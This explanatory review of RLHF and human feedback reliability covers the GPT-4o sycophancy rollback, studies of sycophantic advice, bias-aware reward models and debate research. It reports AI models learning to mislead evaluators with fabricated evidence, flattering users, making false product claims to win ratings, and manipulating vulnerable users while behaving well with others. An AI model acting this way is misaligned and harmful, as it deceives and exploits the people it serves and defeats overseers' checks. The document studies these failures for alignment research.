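The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. People spent as much time on the answers from after training as on those from before, or slightly more, so a drop in their effort doesn't explain the result.

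The finding is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They describe their own evidence as partial, but think the bugs are enough to cast doubt on the conclusions.

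People did accept more of the wrong answers, so a model that exploits a flawed reward can produce mistakes that careful people miss. We still don't know whether ordinary RLHF does this, or how often. Chandna and colleagues also point out that training on annotators' feedback differs from training on users' feedback. In 2025 a company trained a model on users' feedback, and the results were public.

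### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

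OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

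This can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and thumbs ratings favour the flattering one by 2. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the other 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the primary reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

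OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on signals such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users like flattery at first, such a trial will reward the same fault that training did.

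OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics are good. It also planned to offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and to put more weight on long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. These were promises, and we can't tell from the two accounts how well they worked.

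Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

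### Approval now and approval later

People may like a sycophantic answer and still be worse off for it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Because every post had the same verdict, any error by a model counted as sycophancy, so some of the 51% may be poor judgement. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, though this figure excludes answers that took no clear position, which were the majority for most models. According to the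 2025 preprint of the same title, the tests ran from March to August 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the Reddit community had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. One of these also varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

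| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, person or AI (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault 75% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had read a supportive one. Knowing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgement. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective.

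The experiments had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to give a low rating to a chatbot that condemned them. The study also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised. The study is still good evidence that a single conversation can change how people see a conflict, and that developers can't tell from users' ratings when the change is for the worse.

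Asking for the rating a week later might not help much. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and someone who is convinced she was right and never hears the other side may still think the advice was excellent. Her later rating would be more useful to a developer than her first only if she had since learned something new about the advice's consequences.

*RLHS* (2025) tries to supply this information by simulating what happens after the user acts on an answer and collecting feedback afterward. In a marketplace experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the real benefit to users fell below zero. The model learned, for example, to claim falsely that a product had 8K resolution. When trained on hindsight feedback instead, the model said when a product didn't meet the user's requirements.

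Shopping is a favourable case for ratings given in hindsight, because a buyer soon finds out what a screen can do. The consequences of advice about a friendship are slower to appear and harder to simulate. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, and people rating it in hindsight would then give it a low score.

Researchers also know little about which answers people find sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how studies measure sycophancy and found that they don't evaluate how people perceive it. An automatic test may not distinguish between a user who changes a model's answer with a good argument and one who changes it by insisting.

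### When training reduces sycophancy

Optimising for human approval sometimes makes a model more truthful. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The selected answers repeated users' mistakes and followed their wrong suggestions less often. However, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model, the prompts and the training method as well as on the annotators' bias.

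A better reward helps more than weaker optimisation alone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model favour sycophancy less just by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. They also used reward models to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by the ordinary reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical one that always preferred truthful answers.

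Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the policy as little as possible. In the earlier example with a brake of 0.5, the penalty is

0.5 × log(m₁ / m₀) = 0.5 × log(20.1 / 5.8) = 0.62

Subtracting 0.62 from the score of every agreeing answer keeps the share of such answers at 10%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

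The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement, even when the model simply accepts a user's framing without comment. A model trained to avoid the penalty may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right. The developer can check this for questions with known answers, but in a quarrel between friends they have heard only the user's side.

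## Can a better model of human choice correct the errors?

Standard reward models assume that people compare answers by a single score and that their mistakes are random. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a developer who knew the pattern could in principle correct for it. Many attempts start from the rationality parameter, β, a number for how reliably people pick the option they value more:

P(A over B) = e^(βr_A) / (e^(βr_A) + e^(βr_B))

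Suppose answer A scores 1 point more than answer B. With a β of 0.25, people choose A 56.2% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. With a β of 1, which gives the plain Bradley–Terry model, they choose it 73.1% of the time, and with a β of 4, 98.2%.

### Reliable people or strong preferences?

The formula multiplies every reward by β, so doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. An annotator who chooses A over B 98.2% of the time may value A 1 point more and have a β of 4, or value it 4 points more and have a β of 1. More comparisons would measure the 98.2% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

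A developer who only wants to rank answers can set β to 1 and ignore the problem. It matters more in training, which weighs rewards against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the scale of the rewards affects the result. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by 7.4 if A's reward is 1 point higher, and by 55 if it is 2 points higher. The problem also affects comparisons between annotators. If one chooses A 73.1% of the time and another 98.2%, the second may be four times as reliable or may care four times as much.

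A single β can't correct a consistent bias either. Any positive β implies that people choose the better answer more than half the time. If 75% of labels favour a flattering answer over an accurate one, the reward model will score the flattering answer higher whatever β the developer picks. Its lead is 1.1 points if β is 1 and 11 points if β is 0.1, because a lower β requires a larger difference in score to produce the same 75% split.

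### A separate β for each judgement

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each label its own β. One of its examples is the Linda problem, which describes a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but this can't be true because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

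A language model acts as the judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The label then gets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. Suppose three annotators get the Linda question wrong and one gets it right. If β is 1 for everyone, the wrong answer leads by 1.1 points. If D is 0.5 for each wrong choice and 0.3 for the right one, the right answer leads by 2.6.

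Horter and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels, not real annotators' choices. They took two sets of questions written to provoke biases and turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and a biased one. The smaller set, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases: anchoring (clinging to an initial figure or idea), the conjunction fallacy (the mistake in the Linda problem), the gambler's fallacy, the sunk cost fallacy, the regression fallacy, overconfidence, and neglect of base rates and of sample size. The larger set, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. The simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. The researchers then trained a reward model and a policy on these labels.

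| Model | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Trained with a separate β for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Lower fixed values of β did no better than 1, as the formula predicts, and neither did random ones. The improvement over the untrained model on BRU could be due to chance, since the test had only 21 questions. On CogBias, the untrained model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Training also rewarded the model for giving a clear A or B, so some of its gain on that test may come from learning the answer format.

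The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The judge could tell the biased answer from the correct one 98.0% of the time on BRU and 82.2% on CogBias. On the 21 CogBias biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. On the four where the judge was close to guessing, the method gained at most one point. A developer with such an accurate judge might do as well by letting it choose the answers, or by deleting the labels it flags. Horter and colleagues don't compare their method with either alternative.

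One of their tests does show that such a judge should consider the annotator's choice as well as the question. When they set β based solely on how likely a question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on BRU was only 9.4%. This method discounts a statistician's correct answer to the Linda question as much as a wrong answer.

The questions in these datasets have correct answers, so we can reasonably assume people would want to avoid the mistakes. It is harder to assume that someone who prefers a warm answer to a blunt one would want that preference corrected. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic.

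### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

Annotators can also be reliable but compare something other than what the algorithm assumes. When people compare clips of a robot, the algorithm usually assumes that they prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, or how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done. If actions have predictable results,

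regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the robot could still collect from that point on. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away.

| | Clip A: two steps towards the goal | Clip B: two steps away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| V at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

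The clips have the same summed reward, so the formula predicts that people who judge by summed reward choose each half the time. If people judge by regret instead, and β is 1, it predicts that they choose clip A 98.2% of the time. Regret resembles the advantage that the COACH algorithm uses, but it compares an action with the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour.

To test which measure people use, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a grid. Drivers earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and took a small penalty for each move. The instructions presented the points as dollars. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the summed reward and the regret of any clip. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.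 The model based on summed reward gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 54% (an average loss of 0.62), and the one based on regret gave them 57% (0.57). Guessing would give 50% (0.69). Regret therefore predicted the choices better, but neither measure predicted them well.

The benefit was clearer when data were scarce. With all the choices, both models learned to drive nearly perfectly, but with between 18 and 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, that model did worse than driving at random.

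Comparisons by summed reward also can't rule out some mistaken rewards. Suppose a developer adds 2 points to the reward for every step. Each two-step clip gains 4 points, so every comparison stays the same. But the robot now earns a point per step instead of losing one, so its best plan is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons by regret can rule out this reward because the best behaviour has changed. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake.

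The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, but an annotator watching an expert chess program may not know which move was the mistake.

### Gains, losses and single labels

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth, and that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues base a training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, on this theory. The method needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, rather than a comparison between two answers.

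Like DPO, the method has no separate reward model. An answer's score, r, is the log ratio from InstructGPT's brake, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training started. The reference point z is the policy's average drift from the starting model. Leaving out a scaling factor, training tries to increase

value of a desirable answer = w₊ / (1 + e^−(r − z))

value of an undesirable answer = w₋ / (1 + e^−(z − r))

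so it pushes desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Loss aversion enters only if the developer sets w₋ higher than w₊. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses the method to make reasoning models more accurate, notes that it also copes well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

The curve limits the damage from careless labels. If both weights are 1, a label pulls with a force of 0.25 when the answer is at the reference point. If someone marks an answer as undesirable when it is 6 points above the reference point, the force is only 0.002, compared with 0.998 in the plain Bradley–Terry model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) also describes the method as resilient to noise. However, a justified complaint about an answer the model has come to favour strongly will have little effect on training.

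In experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the method did as well as or better than methods that learn from comparisons. They suggest that successful training methods work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. An improved chatbot is weak evidence for this explanation, because it doesn't show that annotators feel losses more strongly than gains when they judge text. The method also doesn't detect biased labels, such as a thumbs-up for flattery.

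### What a fast choice reveals

If someone skips every product that a shopping site recommends, her choices don't show which ones she dislikes most, but how long she takes to skip each one may. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology to combine choices with response times.

In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options until she has enough to decide. The evidence drifts towards the option she prefers at a speed u, the strength of her preference, but it also fluctuates randomly. She chooses A if it reaches a threshold of +a and B if it reaches −a. A strong preference carries the evidence to the threshold quickly, so fast choices tend to signal strong preferences. A cautious person has a high threshold and takes longer, but chooses more consistently. The formulas are

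P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β equal to 2a, so caution plays the part of reliability. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing it by the average time gives the estimator:

u / a = average choice / average decision time

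If someone chooses A nine times and B once, and takes 20 seconds in total, the estimate is (9 − 1) / 20 = 0.4. The researchers calculate this for every pair, then use linear regression to work out how much the person values each feature of the options.

Choices reveal only the product of u and a, but this ratio gives a second equation. Together they separate the strength of a preference from the care taken in choosing, as long as the evidence fluctuates equally for everyone. The values of u and a below are invented.

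| Annotator | Strength u | Threshold a | Chooses A | Average time | Estimate of u / a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a strong preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 1 |
| Has a weak preference, is careful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s | 0.25 |
| Has a weak preference, is hasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 s | 1 |

The first two annotators make the same choices, and only their response times distinguish them. The hasty annotator gets the same estimate as the one with a strong preference, so pooling people without adjusting for caution can mislead. If one person's threshold stays the same, the estimates still rank the options correctly for that person.

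The researchers tested the estimator in simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times. In one, 42 people had chosen between gambles on snacks. In all three datasets, the estimator identified the best option more reliably than a method using choices alone, given the same amount of the person's time. The researchers reported the spread of error rates across people rather than a single figure for the gain. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. But the test favoured the estimator, because the drift-diffusion model it was built on also generated the simulated choices and times.

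Comparing two long chatbot answers is a harder case. People spend most of the time reading, and a fast choice may come from someone who barely read the answers. The researchers acknowledge that crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times.

### Changing people to fit the model

A developer can also try to get people to choose the way a formula assumes, rather than look for a formula that fits how they already choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with formulas including those based on summed reward and regret. They showed people the relevant number for each clip, trained them to judge by it, or changed only the wording of the question.

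Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their choices close to the intended model. Showing the numbers is useful only as a demonstration, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training worked less well when people had to apply it to a new task. For one of the models, it had no effect on the new task, perhaps because the session was too tiring. Rewording the question, the easiest method, worked reliably only for some models in some settings.

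These methods matter mainly for tasks with many steps. Most chatbot training compares single answers, where the difference between summed reward and regret largely disappears. The methods could become more useful as developers collect judgements of long conversations or of agents carrying out tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing what those people want. This is plausible when the original question was ambiguous. If a van takes a foolish risk and gets lucky, "Which is better?" could refer to the decision or the result. Telling people to judge the decision makes their answers easier to interpret. But the researchers set the rewards in these tasks, so the participants had few wishes of their own for the training to change. An annotator judging political advice brings her own views, and training her to give predictable answers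 might suppress them.

A better fit between labels and formula doesn't show whether this has happened. If a company taught its annotators to always prefer the more agreeable answer, its reward model would predict their choices very well. A more useful test is to explain to annotators what the training was meant to do, have them judge some items again, and see whether they stand by their choices.

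Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formally define manipulation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A system overrides a person's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, judged by her own goals. An advertisement that persuades her to buy something useless to her would count, even though a system that observed only her purchases would conclude that she liked it. The definition is very broad, since it also counts failing to help an irrational person become rational, and applying it requires already knowing what the person wants.

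### The same choices from different wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that no one can infer what a person wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a goal and a planner, which is the rule that turns the goal into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the goal was.

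An annotator who chooses the longer of two answers 73.1% of the time provides a small example. Let g be how much more she values the longer answer and h a habit of choosing length for its own sake. Then

P(longer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βg + h))

and any values that make βg + h equal to 1 fit her choices equally well.

| Explanation | g | β | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the longer answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
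| She likes it slightly and chooses very reliably | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| She doesn't care, but clicks the longer one by habit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She prefers the shorter one, but thinks the job calls for length | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| She prefers the shorter one and tends to choose what she doesn't want | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A policy trained to please her should write longer answers if either of the first two explanations is true, and shorter ones if either of the last two is. Watching her in more situations may not help. The problem remains even under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumption that the observer can already predict everything she will do.

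When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. By this measure, "she wants nothing and always behaves like this" is among the simplest explanations, since it adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the true one.

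They also argue that the true explanation is probably more complicated than these empty ones, because it must include the details of human bias. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the measure of complexity depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. The basic result that any goal can fit any behaviour doesn't depend on the conjecture or the measure.

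### What can break the tie

People constantly infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The most basic is that people usually choose what they want, which makes β positive and rules out the last explanation in the table. Horter and colleagues add the assumption that someone who falls for a textbook bias would want the correct answer.

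Items of known quality can reveal a habit. Suppose the annotator chooses the longer answer 73.1% of the time when the extra length is only padding. If padding is worth nothing to her, g is zero and h must be 1. When the longer answer adds information, she chooses it 88.1% of the time, so βg + h is 2. Subtracting the habit leaves a preference of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The calculation assumes that her habit is equally strong on both kinds of pair and that she doesn't like padding. A developer could check the second assumption by telling her that the padding adds nothing and asking her to choose again.

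Response times can help separate a strong preference from a careful choice, but not a preference from a habit, because someone who always clicks the longer answer may do so quickly.

Knowing how someone reached a decision would help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is better, and she decides to stay in. If she judged by the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she judged by Bob's betting, she expects to lose and may be trying to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to see whether her estimate of her chances came from the cards or from Bob's betting, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. Since Alice is human, the researcher would first have to work out which activity in her brain represented the cards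 and which represented Bob.

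## What have AI researchers asked psychologists to find out?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, asked psychologists and other social scientists to test by experiment when people's judgements are reliable. They argued that training AI on human judgement will succeed only if people give good answers, and that most AI safety researchers don't have the background to find out whether they do.

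### Learning values by asking questions

Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. They use "values" to mean people's detailed preferences about particular cases, not general goals such as happiness. These preferences are hard to separate from facts. For example, a system must be able to recognise gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and they cite commercial classifiers that misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women.

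The alternative, which RLHF uses, is to ask people to judge many particular cases and to train AI on their answers. If everyone answered accurately, the only remaining problems would be in the machine learning.

Irving and Askell expect people to answer many questions wrongly. People have biases, which affect quick answers most. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, as when a malpractice case involves both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more reasoning than one person can do. And some right answers depend on local custom, such as how much money to return to a person who trusted you with it.

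The target is therefore the answer a person would give if she knew everything relevant, had unlimited time and had corrected her biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell accept that it may not be well defined for real people, who don't have a perfectly rational self beneath their errors. They treat this as another reason to study how people actually judge.

### People in the place of the AI

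Their main example is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska system has no further objection, Bali wins. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem herself. Developers would train both systems to win, in the hope that the most convincing argument is usually a true one.

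Debate could also make a judge's faults worse. Debaters have a reason to point out her prejudice if she would then drop it, but to confirm it if she enjoys hearing it confirmed. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves on a judge's own judgment if her ability is above some threshold and amplifies her weaknesses if it is below. In a 2018 talk, Askell described this as a threshold of "rationality and goodness". The threshold is hypothetical and could differ from one question to the next.

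Mathematicians can calculate the threshold for majority voting. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. For debate, nobody knows where the threshold is or whether people are above it.

In 2019, AI systems could not hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two people debate in their place before a human judge. Researchers who study how people use computers have long used a similar technique, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. In Irving and Askell's version, the judge would know that the debaters were people. An experimental psychologist could run the whole study without any machine learning.

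Irving and Askell gave several reasons not to wait for better machines. AI safety researchers were mostly working with video games, simulated robots and simple grids, where problems with human judgement might never appear. People could already hold conversations about value-laden questions, where those problems might appear. If a method failed, finding out early would leave more time to try another. Irving and Askell also could not rule out that training would need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgements, which would be too much to organise at the last minute. They expected the findings to remain useful even if the algorithms changed, because people would not change.

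### What a useful experiment needs

The experiment tests whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Honest debaters may win most of the time only because their opponents are bad at lying, so researchers would have to train the debaters, let them practise and keep the best ones. A better liar might still exist even after this selection.

The task also has to meet conditions that are hard to satisfy together. The researchers must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but she still needs some facts she can check. Neither side should be able to prove its case within the space allowed, and tone of voice or hesitation must not reveal who is lying. Ideally the subject would also be realistic and involve known biases, but the questions people most need help with tend to have no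 agreed answer.

Irving and Askell describe a few informal trials. In one, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on a blank screen, and each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. However, a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details that fast, though an AI system might not.

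They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson who sat in on the debate believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve certain logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Because the two debates had different subjects, we can't tell whether the judge's questions explain the different results, and Irving and Askell don't present the debates as data.

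### The seven questions

Irving and Askell list seven questions about judges and note that most of them apply to any method that learns from people. Researchers have since worked on nearly all seven, often without debate in mind.

| Question from 2019 | Studies that bear on it | Is there an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How good are people at judging without training? | Debates with human and AI debaters; tests with persuasive wrong answers | Partly. Results depend on the task |
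| Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? | Repeated items, hidden test items, forecasting tournaments | Partly. The checks catch careless work better than poor reasoning |
| Do people who judge well in one subject judge well in others? | Research on expertise | Not for judging arguments |
| Can training make people better judges? | Courses in forecasting; Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lessons in judging robots | Partly. Lessons may not carry over to a new task |
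| Which kinds of question do people answer best? | Experiments with wording and screen layout | Partly. Answers change, but it is often unclear which version is more accurate |
| Which rules make a debate easier to judge? | Trials of different debate formats | Partly. One promising rule needs replication |
| How can people work together to judge better? | Experiments with pooled answers and group discussion | Yes for some factual tasks, unclear for training AI |

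The second and third questions matter most where nobody knows the right answer. A developer can pick good judges by testing them on questions with known answers, but this helps only if the same people also judge well on questions without them. Irving and Askell point out that knowledge of one subject often fails to carry over to others, but they hope that skill in weighing arguments carries over better.

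Irving and Askell use the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as a model for studying whether people can be trained to judge better. Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. A brief course in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. Irving and Askell imagine finding or training "superjudges" in the same way. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, though, which is an advantage that judgments about values lack.

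If people turn out to be bad at answering some kind of question, a developer can rephrase it or train the AI system not to claim an answer. Irving and Askell call the second option, giving up, their "most powerful intervention". It works only if the developer knows which questions people answer badly, so it depends on answers to the earlier questions for psychologists.

### Would the results still apply?

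Irving and Askell acknowledge that findings about human debaters may not transfer to AI ones. Their main worry is that honest debaters may win too easily in the laboratory, because experts usually have more practice telling the truth than constructing a consistent lie. This would make debate look safer than it is, so a failure in an all-human experiment is more credible than a success.

They reply that comparisons between debate formats may transfer to AI even if absolute success rates don't. If judges do reliably better with one format than another, a developer can choose it without knowing how accurate it will be with future AI systems. Experiments with people could at least narrow the choice before tests with machines. But comparisons can also mislead. Giving each debater 15 seconds to list details would help a judge catch human liars but might do nothing against a fluent chatbot.

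Progress in AI has weakened the practical case for human stand-ins. Chatbots can now argue at length about almost anything, and they cost less than experts. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. This stops the opponent from changing the meaning of an ambiguous claim. People are poor substitutes for models here because nobody can save a copy of a person.

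UK AISI still recommends human participants where language models can't yet follow a method well enough. For example, it wants researchers to have people try a new form of debate designed to deal with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. Better models can replace only the debaters, and the seven questions are mainly about the judges, so researchers still need to study people to answer them.

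In the work the paper describes, social scientists design experiments on human judgement together with machine learning researchers. Jobs of this kind were rare in the years that followed, and someone who studies institutions or labour markets would find little to do in the seven questions. Readers often take the title as an invitation to social scientists of every kind, and Irving and Askell encouraged this reading by naming economics, political science and law among the relevant fields.

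### Later agendas

In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI said it would hire social scientists full time to do some of this work. Its researchers had also helped organise a workshop at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences.

In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), Curtis, Iyer and colleagues moved the focus from the individual judge to society. Their 15 proposals came mostly from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and range from legal liability to protection for whistleblowers. Three directly concern human feedback: better ways to combine the preferences of different groups, experiments on which forms of public deliberation lead to lasting agreement about AI, and closer tests of reward models.

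Curtis and colleagues argue that developers should check more than how well a reward model predicts comparisons it hasn't seen. If the model is supposed to favour honesty, developers should test whether it does. Curtis and colleagues also want developers to decide which preferences should count, since a model that learns what people want others to do may restrict those others' freedom. The agenda lists proposals but has no grant programme, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out the complexities of individual preferences.

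UK AISI has stayed closer to the original questions. It asks whether annotators judge better if they discuss their answers, question the model or get help from a weaker AI system, and whether they follow such help too readily. It also asks how long they should spend on each judgement. Taking longer may improve each judgement but leaves fewer judgements to train on, and annotators use their time best by deciding quickly on very hard items as well as very easy ones.

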